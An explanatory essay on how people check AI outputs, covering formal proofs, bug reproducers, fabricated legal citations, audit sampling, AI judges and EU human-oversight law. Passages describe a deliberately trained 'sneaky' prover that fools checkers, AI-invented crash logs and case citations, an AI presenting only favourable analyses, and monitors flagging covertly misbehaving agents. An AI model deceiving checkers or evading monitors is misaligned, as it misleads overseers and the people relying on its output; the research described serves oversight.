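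Some everyday calculations can also come with a proof. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a model to find the largest number that divides two others and to prove its answer. For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21. Both are multiples of 21, and 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21, so any number that divides both must also divide 21 and can't be larger than 21. A checker can confirm this with a few multiplications, without searching for a larger divisor.

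AI systems now produce formal proofs of major new results. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had been trying to solve for decades. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), a formal version passed computer proof checkers, so nobody has to take the argument on trust.

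Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The problem is roughly whether every transformation of a certain kind, acting on an infinite-dimensional space, keeps some smaller part of that space within itself. Claude's paper constructs one that doesn't. If the formal statement had left out the words "infinite-dimensional" and "complex", a quarter turn of a flat sheet of paper would count as an answer, because it moves every line through the centre to a different line. The computer would accept that proof too, although it wouldn't solve the original problem. Comparing the two statements takes an expert, but the formal statement is usually much shorter than the proof, and one expert can check it for everyone else.

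People may also have to work out what a theorem means for them. In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to protect data from quantum computers. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that a computer had checked the proofs in Lean, a language for writing formal mathematics. One paper described a new attack, but the proof could not show whether a bank's systems were at risk, so a panel of cryptographers had to examine that separately. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack does not break the US standards.

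### Tests that anyone can run

For most software, the nearest thing to a proof is a test. People who report a fault often attach a *reproducer*, a short program or list of steps that makes the fault happen again.

The checker has to run the test, because an AI can make up a record of one. In his slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data transfer program curl, examines an AI-written report of a security flaw in curl. The report attributed the flaw to a function that did not exist, and its record of the crash was made up.

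Even a genuine reproducer shows only that something goes wrong. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl's developers 45 reports of supposed security vulnerabilities, with reproducers. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the developers agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the weakness it warned about.

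Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real fault, but most were wrong about whether it was a security problem. Some of these errors were a matter of definition, because curl had recently raised its standard for a vulnerability. Deciding whether an attacker could exploit a bug still required people who knew the program well.

### Quotations, and declining to answer

When a claim depends on a document, an assistant can quote the relevant words and name the source. Software can then confirm that the source contains those words, as it did for Jain and colleagues' raters. But an assistant could accurately quote the NHS's exception for low-dose aspirin and wrongly apply it to ibuprofen. The quotation saves the reader a search, but the reader still has to notice that it is about a different drug. A bare link offers even less protection, because few people open it and many trust an answer more when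 it has one.

An assistant without good evidence can *abstain*, or decline to answer. To know when to abstain, it needs to be *calibrated*, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests of AI models encourage guessing. Saying "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing.

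They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and scoring its response as follows:

*right answer: 1; no answer: 0; wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)*

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% confident would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence it would score 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. For questions about drug interactions, a developer could set the threshold at 99%, so that a wrong answer loses 99 points.

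Abstention requires little effort from users. People tend to handle confidence scores badly, but here the software acts on the score for them. However, an answer that clears the threshold comes without supporting evidence. Users have to trust that someone has tested the assistant on similar questions with known answers. A model that is confidently wrong, as Jain and colleagues' model sometimes was, will still answer.

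### Training a model to be easy to check

If no quotation or test will settle a question, a person may have to follow the AI's reasoning. Developers can train a model to make its reasoning easier to follow, which researchers call *legibility training*.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school maths problems. They trained a large model to play two roles, rewarding it as the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that did the same. Between rounds, they retrained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

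As training went on, people working under a time limit also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder for people to check. But legibility training improved the model's accuracy less than training for correctness alone, so developers have to give up some accuracy to get solutions that people can follow.

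The method also produced a sneaky prover that was good at deceiving people, who became worse at judging its solutions. A developer can keep that model private, but someone else could train one on purpose. The researchers also needed problems with known answers to decide which solutions to reward. Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the approach to longer exchanges, in which the verifier can question one or more provers. It tests the approach on two tasks that also have known answers, a mathematical puzzle and finding faults in code.

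Legible reasoning helps people who want to check but are short of time. It does little for someone who reads only the last line.

### How curl dealt with a flood of bug reports

Writing a plausible bug report, legal brief or research paper used to take skill and time. Ma argues that this effort filtered out many unreliable submissions, and that AI has made such documents much easier to write without making them much easier to check. Software projects, courts and conferences have had to respond.

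curl used to pay people who found security flaws, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. This *bug bounty* put nearly all the burden of checking on curl. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes a security team of seven that received three or four reports a week. Assessing one took anything from hours to several days, and usually involved several people.

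With AI, a person could write a report in minutes and lose nothing if it was wrong, and even a 1% chance of $500 is worth $5. Stenberg told LWN, a news site about free software, that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

curl tried asking people to declare whether they had used AI. LWN reports that this worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. When curl banned people, they came back with new accounts. On 1 February 2026 curl ended the bounty and left HackerOne, the website through which it had received reports. It returned to the site in March.

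In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by April worthless reports were no longer a problem and 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, the same share as before the flood. Ending the bounty removed a reason to send in guesses, but it may explain little of the improvement. Developers from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools were a large part of the reason.

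These tools also made it easier for reporters to meet a burden of proof. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says that producing a good reproducer used to be really complicated and now takes "just a prompt or two". But reports had become hundreds of lines long, and AI was still bad at judging how serious a bug was, so the evidence was not easy for curl to assess.

Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate by April. The team was so overloaded that it accepted none in July, according to Linux.org.ru (3 August 2026, in Russian). Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026 describes about ten arriving each day for several days that month. At that rate, even two hours per report would take 140 hours a week.

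curl then shifted more of the work. Since 26 October, people have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that more than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Reporters therefore have to make a first guess at severity, and volunteers can share the rest of the work. curl also cut the number of proposed code changes that one contributor can have open at a time to two.

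It is too early to say whether outsiders will do much of the checking. When Anthropic's 45 reports arrived in November, curl's own maintainers initially assessed all of them within two weeks, but 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

### Courts and invented cases

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

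Charlotin had found 2,334 such cases worldwide by November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British count had reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

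People who file court documents were already responsible for checking their citations, so courts have mostly restated that duty more firmly. In September 2025, the California Court of Appeal (2025) warned in Noland that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) law library notes that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The court fined the lawyer $10,000. Since 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a court filing in Florida has had to state that the authorities it cites "exist and are accurately cited", including people without a lawyer, according to the National Law Review. LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026) adds that judges can penalise anyone whose filing breaks the rule.

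An honest filer can meet part of this duty in minutes, because Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, has a free tool that checks whether a cited case exists. To find out whether the case supports the argument, the filer has to read it carefully.

Courts, unlike chatbot users, also have opposing parties who benefit from checking citations and exposing false ones. Judges have started to increase that benefit. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered fake citations in their filing. In *Williams v. Honl* (Lagesen, 2026), an Oregon court awarded the other side $8,044.25. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each and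 made them pay their opponents' full legal fees for the appeal, though the court did not expressly find that they had used AI.

Lawyers who fail to check the other side's citations can be denied their costs. In Noland, the court refused to award costs because the opposing lawyers had neither reported the fake citations nor noticed them, as LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) explains. These awards mainly cover work on filings that turned out to be false, so they don't pay for checking the many honest ones. But opposing lawyers have to read the cited cases anyway to answer them.

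The number of cases is falling: Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, so the stricter rules may have contributed little to the decline. The database also counts only the fakes that somebody caught. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, analysed 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that either the opponent or the court had identified the errors.

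Subtler mistakes are harder to count. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that another court had set aside. Checking that the cited cases exist would not catch any of these mistakes.

### Asking authors to explain their own papers

The organisers of STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, worry about papers whose authors don't understand them, even when the proofs are correct. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without knowing the field. The authors may then be unable to answer basic questions after their talk.

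For its 2027 meeting, STOC limits each author to five papers and publishes every submission with its authors' names. Authors also have to send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI but are expected to disclose it.

The video requirement makes authors show that they understand their paper, so reviewers don't have to establish this themselves. It is useful because someone who has worked on a proof for a year could probably record a talk about it in an afternoon, while someone who got the proof from a chatbot would first have to learn the subject, perhaps for months. The video provides no evidence that the theorem is true, so reviewers still have to check the proof.

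Watching every video once would take nearly 700 hours, at 25 minutes for each of the 1,665 papers on STOC's public list of submissions. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* avoids this burden by making viewing optional. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Authors can't know whether a reviewer will watch, so they have a reason to prepare properly.

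Submissions have roughly doubled despite the new rules. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and lists 1,665 for 2027, though that number may fall if some authors sent no video. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The five-paper limit may have kept the list shorter, but it doesn't restrict people who submit only one or two papers, and many more people can now write a paper.

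The committee has 99 members, with about 17 papers per member, up from eight. It will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027. Until then nobody can say whether the videos helped reviewers, and even afterwards it will be hard to tell how many people the requirement discouraged from submitting.

### When demanding proof backfires

An AI system can meet a burden of proof by presenting only the evidence that favors its claim. Suppose it runs 20 independent analyses of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of making the drug look effective. There is a 64% chance that at least one will. The system could then present only that result, with its data and code, and anyone who reran the analysis would get the same answer. To prevent this, the checker can choose the test in advance or require a record of every analysis. Courts rely partly on the opponent to bring the missing evidence. The American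 Bar Association's model rules also require lawyers to disclose binding decisions that they know go against their client, if the other side hasn't mentioned them.

People can also fill in a required form without doing the work behind it. A signature takes the same effort whether or not the signer has read the cases. In *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, the National Law Review argues that new certificates therefore add nothing to the duty US federal lawyers already had. It proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite. But when the court challenged the New York lawyers, they supplied copies of their invented cases, and ChatGPT had invented the copies too.

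Another National Law Review article proposes that filers link each citation to a reputable legal database. This is better because the filer doesn't control the database. Software could reject a filing with a dead link before a judge saw it. It could not check whether the linked case supported the argument, so courts would still need somebody to read at least a sample of the cases.

Many answers can't easily be proved. No quotation or test can establish whether the man with the sore back should change jobs, or whether a new law will work. Ma accepts that science outside mathematics has no formal proofs, and says blueprints are meant only to make arguments easier to inspect. It is also hard to prove that something doesn't exist, such as a court decision against one's client. If an assistant could say only what it could prove, it would be useless for most advice, and it might steer people towards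 questions that are easy to settle instead of those they care about. A developer could let it give a clearly labelled opinion on a career but require it to withhold unsupported advice about medicines.

A burden of proof can also shut out honest people when evidence is expensive to produce. People often represent themselves in court because they can't afford a lawyer, and a fine of several thousand dollars could ruin them. Free tools like the Free Law Project's lookup make the duty more reasonable by making it cheaper to meet. A court could also let people correct a first mistake before fining them.

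Who a limit affects depends on how it is designed. STOC's limit of five papers per author affects only its most prolific authors, and anyone can ask for an exception to its rules, according to its call for papers. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, allows 20 papers per author but only one from people who have never published at a major conference in the field, according to *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*. A newcomer with two good papers therefore has to hold one back. ICLR may have good reason to expect more weak papers from newcomers, but a past publication is evidence about the author, and reviewers still have to check whether the new paper is right.

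## Where should scarce careful checks go?

Even when AI systems supply proofs, tests and quotations, people still have to check some outputs, and they can rarely check all of them well. Suppose a company's AI system sends customers 10,000 answers a month, 100 of them wrong, and the company can pay for 50 hours of checking. It could spread those hours over every answer, check a random sample, or check the answers that seem most doubtful.

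| How the company spends 50 hours | Answers checked | Time on each | Share of errors noticed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A light check of everything | 10,000 | 18 seconds | 10% | 10 |
| A thorough check of a random sample | 500 | 6 minutes | 90% | 4 or 5 |
| A thorough check of the most doubtful answers | 500 | 6 minutes | 90% | 36, if these answers include 40 of the errors |

The ranking depends on the shares, which are invented. Light checking would do no better than the random sample if people noticed only 5% of errors, which is about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught late in a session. How well checking doubtful answers works depends on the method for picking them.

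The random sample catches the fewest errors here, but it gives the company the best estimate of how many errors there are. If 500 thorough checks find four or five errors, about 1% of all answers are probably wrong. If light checks of every answer find ten, either nearly all the answers are right or the checkers missed most of the mistakes. An *audit* is a careful check of a sample of outputs that someone other than the producer chooses.

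### How many checks does an audit take?

If a share *p* of outputs is wrong and a checker notices each error with probability *q*, the chance that *n* random checks turn up at least one error is

1 − (1 − *pq*)*ⁿ*

When 1% of outputs are wrong, a perfect checker needs to check 299 outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A checker who notices half the errors needs to check 598. At the DeepMind participants' pace of 2.4 minutes a sentence, the first checker would take about 12 hours and the second about 24.

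| Share of outputs that are wrong | Checks needed if checkers notice every error | If they notice half | If they notice 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 | 299,572 |

The total number of outputs barely affects how many checks are needed once it is much larger than the sample. The same 299 checks are enough for a hundred thousand answers or ten million, so the share of answers that needs checking falls as AI systems produce more.

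An audit that finds no errors is harder to interpret, because careless checking can produce the same result. If checkers who catch every error find none in 299 sampled answers, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its answers are wrong. If they notice only half the errors, that limit rises to 2%, and if they notice a tenth, it rises to 10%. The company can measure how careful its checkers are by planting known errors in the sample, as with sentinel tasks.

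Auditors also face the low-prevalence effect, since 299 checks at a 1% error rate will include only about three mistakes. But a company that needs 12 hours of checking can split it into short sessions among several people, which it couldn't do if it wanted someone to read everything.

### Rare errors that do serious harm

If one answer in 10,000 recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, a random sample of 500 has only a 5% chance of including one of those answers. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the company would need to check 29,956 randomly chosen answers without making a mistake.

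*Risk-weighted sampling* means checking a larger share of the outputs where a mistake would do most harm. If 5% of the company's answers are about medicines, and these include all the dangerous ones, one medicine answer in 500 is dangerous. Checking 500 medicine answers gives a 63% chance of finding a dangerous one, and checking 1,497 gives a 95% chance.

The company then has to correct for the uneven sample when it estimates its overall error rate. Suppose 4% of medicine answers and 1% of other answers are wrong, and the company takes half its sample from each group. About 2.5% of the sample will be wrong. Weighting each group by its share of all answers, 5% for medicine and 95% for the rest, gives the true rate of 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.15%.

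Uneven sampling can also make the overall estimate less precise. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by how confident the model was, checked 200, and weighted the results. Their estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from each group, and by 2.5 points when they checked in proportion to each group's size. A plain random sample would have been off by about 2.8 points. A company that wants to measure its ordinary error rate and also find its worst errors may need two samples.

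Risk-weighting only helps with dangers somebody has thought of. If the most harmful answers turn out to be about preserving food at home, a sample of medical answers will miss them, so some checks should still go to a random sample of all answers.

### Confident errors and false alarms

People who see only the outputs an AI is unsure about will miss its confident errors, however carefully they check. In Google DeepMind's routing study, about 125 wrong verdicts went unreviewed because the AI was confident in them.

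Models are often too confident. Choi and colleagues asked eight models to answer questions about images and say how likely they were to be right. All eight overestimated their accuracy on average, by 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by as much as 59.6 for another model. More confident answers were still generally more likely to be right, so a company can use confidence to sort outputs even if the stated probabilities are inaccurate. To estimate how many confident errors it is missing, it also has to check a random sample of the confident outputs.

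A company can have a separate monitor flag suspicious outputs instead of relying on a model's own confidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a long technical review, points out that even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who review the flags. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a million harmless actions produce 10,000 false alarms. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of those, a million actions produce only 80 real alarms. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99% of the time, so the company would again face the problem of paying people to find rare errors.

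Flagging can still work better than having people review every case. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues on AI agents that misbehaved covertly. Sending people only the flagged cases improved detection by about 15% over full review, at the same false-alarm rate of 1%. Results could differ for ordinary mistakes or at a different false-alarm rate.

### How much review can citations and confidence save?

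In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much of an AI tool's output a financial firm would have to review. Four models did six kinds of document work, including copying details from fund documents, checking whether accounts balanced, and summarising long filings. Each model worked in three ways: doing only the task, doing the task while citing a passage and stating its confidence for each item, and doing all of that and then checking its own work.

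Ahuja assumed that reviewers would start with the items that had the lowest confidence scores and stop when they expected no more than 1% of items to still contain errors. For each set-up, Ahuja chose the stopping point using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Share needing review | Set-ups that stayed within the 1% limit | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
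| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| The same, plus a self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Citations and stated confidence saved work because reviewers could use the confidence to decide what to skip. They didn't make the tools more accurate. Adding a self-check reduced the share of output that needed review a little further, but took nearly twice as long as citations and confidence alone.

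The fall from 100% to 49% somewhat overstates the benefit, because Ahuja's method let reviewers skip an item only on the basis of its stated confidence. The plain tools made no mistakes when copying details from fund documents, so a firm that had learned this from a pilot could have audited a sample of that work instead of reviewing it all.

The saving also depends on the task. When the tools summarised real filings, their confidence was almost useless for telling right statements from wrong ones. Given one of each, the right statement would have had the higher confidence only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The study was small, and four of the six tasks used artificial documents that were tidier than real ones, so a firm might have to review more than 49% in practice.

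The calculation also leaves out careless reviewers. Suppose 5.2% of items are wrong, as in the set-up with citations and confidence, and reviewers read half of the items. Suppose also that the half they skip contains errors amounting to 1% of all items, and the half they read contains the other 4.2%. If they notice only half of the errors in what they read, 3.1% of all items will still be wrong after review, about three times the limit.

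### When is an AI auditor cheaper?

A company could also have a second AI model do the auditing. If it only wants to know how accurate its system is, it can let the AI judge grade thousands of outputs and correct the result for the judge's mistakes. Choi and colleagues give the correction as

*true accuracy = (share the judge accepts − share of wrong answers it accepts) / (share of right answers it accepts − share of wrong answers it accepts)*

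Suppose the judge accepts 75% of all answers, including 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The system's accuracy is then (0.75 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 70%. But if the company believed that the judge accepted 50% of wrong answers, it would estimate the accuracy at 62.5%. People therefore have to check enough right and wrong answers to measure both acceptance rates precisely.

Measuring the judge can take more human work than auditing the system directly. By Choi and colleagues' formula, it takes about 2.4 times as many human checks in this example to reach the same precision, even if the judge costs nothing to run. A judge that accepted 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would need only about 0.4 times as many checks as the direct audit.

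Real judges rarely reduced the number of human checks needed. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings in which one model judged another's answers. On text questions, only six pairings needed fewer human checks than a direct audit, and on image questions, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but using it would have taken four times as many human checks as auditing GPT-5.5 directly. A judge can look accurate by accepting nearly every answer from a model that is usually right.

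In the six better pairings, using the judge saved money only if each human check cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pairing. A rater who earns $20 an hour and takes 2.4 minutes per check costs 80 cents a check. At that price, the judge would save money in three of the six pairings and roughly break even in a fourth. If a specialist charged $100 for an hour's careful check, the judge would save money in all six. The best case was a strong model, GPT-5.5, judging a much weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B.

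These comparisons favour the AI judge slightly, because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test it on. They also cover only multiple-choice questions and assume that the human checks are always right. A judge that doesn't help measure a system's accuracy, which is all these comparisons cover, could still find individual errors for people to look at.

### Laws that require a human overseer

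Some laws require human oversight without setting a standard for how much it must catch. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

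These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU product laws already cover. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

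Knowing about automation bias doesn't make someone check, just as recent security training didn't make hospital staff better at avoiding fake emails. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause the bias. For example, a provider can add a warning and a stop button, but the employer decides how much time a reviewer has for each case.

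*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily determine whether oversight is effective. An inspector can check that a stop button works, but would have to stage a failure to find out whether the overseer would press it.

Green (2021) makes a stronger objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies call for, so requiring it creates a false sense of security and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm. Suppose a council buys software that wrongly refuses some people housing support. The council can defend buying the software by saying that a caseworker approves every decision, and it can blame the caseworker when a refusal turns out to be wrong.

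Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The experiment would expose a caseworker who approves everything, before the software harmed anyone. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) points out that this approach is harder to apply where people disagree about which decisions are right. For example, an agency can count injuries more easily than unfair refusals.

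### Designing for overseers who may fail

Laux accepts much of Green's case but thinks better institutions could make oversight more reliable. Laux wants these institutions to assume that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, such as boredom, lack of time, or an auditor's wish to be rehired by the company it audits.

Laux suggests rotating auditors to keep them independent, though a new auditor may know less about the system. Audit bodies could also compete with and check one another. People affected by a decision could appeal it, and overseers might be liable for negligence. Tests of how well overseers perform should be public, so that people can tell real oversight from a formality.

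Laux also recommends group decisions, because several people are harder to corrupt and may notice different things. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Laux argues that two people are usually too few to gain much accuracy by combining their judgments. That is true when people vote, but Article 14 requires both to agree. If each reviewer would wrongly confirm 70% of false matches, and they judged independently, they would both confirm only 49%. The gain would shrink if each relied on the other to check carefully.

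Laux proposed these measures as design principles and did not test them. They address incentives more directly than Article 14 does, but liability and rotation can't give a caseworker more time per case.

### Reasons to keep a check that catches little

A human check may be worth keeping even if it rarely catches an error. A person who is refused housing support may want someone to explain the decision, listen to objections and take responsibility for it. Laux lists legitimacy, accountability and dignity among the usual reasons for human oversight, alongside accuracy and safety.

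These reasons support giving someone real power over the decision. Jarmak warns that naming a person who can't stop or change an action "assigns accountability without control". The hurried caseworker who approves every refusal doesn't usefully check the decisions or meaningfully explain them.

An appeal serves these purposes better, and it also directs caseworkers to likely mistakes. The applicant knows facts that the software may have got wrong, such as how many children live at home, and has a strong reason to point out the error. A caseworker who spends an hour on each of 20 appeals will probably correct more mistakes than one who spends a minute on each of 1,200 decisions. But people can't appeal against an error they don't know about, and some lack the time or confidence to try. The council would still need to audit refusals that nobody has challenged.

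Regular checking may also preserve skill. Jarmak cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people overseeing automated factories who step in only when something unusual happens may become too unfamiliar with normal operation to recognise when something is unusual. Nobody has measured how far this applies to people who oversee AI agents, but the argument is a reason to give them some ordinary cases to check.

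### What should happen to unchecked output?

However an organisation spends its budget, most outputs will go unchecked, or at least wait. The organisation can accept these outputs, hold them until someone has checked them, or let the AI system take only actions that someone can later undo.

Whether to hold an output for a check depends on what an error and a delay would cost. If 1% of outputs are wrong and holding one for a check costs $1 in lost time, accepting outputs unchecked is cheaper when an error costs less than $100. By that test, a caretaker should order the $40 pump at once, but a pharmacist should check advice that could damage someone's kidneys before anyone follows it.

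Holding outputs also gives the producer a reason to make them easy to check, because they are useless until someone approves them. But the queue may grow until reviewers approve everything just to clear it. An organisation that can't check outputs as fast as they arrive should produce fewer or find a safe way to let some through.

Allowing only reversible actions is often the best compromise. An AI agent could move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, or draft an email without sending it. If an error would cost $1,000 but undoing it in time prevents 95% of the harm, the expected loss per output falls from $10 to 50 cents, which is less than the cost of waiting. But somebody still has to notice the error in time, and some actions are hard to undo fully. The company can correct its advice about ibuprofen the next day, but the man with the sore back may already have taken the drug.

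Jarmak recommends expanding an agent's freedom one kind of action at a time. Hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that the agent can safely change passwords. By the same arithmetic as for audits, it takes 299 successes in a row to be 95% confident that an action fails less than 1% of the time. If a failure would be disastrous, even 1% is far too high, and the agent may never build up a long enough record to act without approval.

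The organisation also has to test that its default works. Jarmak built a queue to hold actions until a person approved them, then found on inspection that some scripts let unapproved actions through when a required component was missing.
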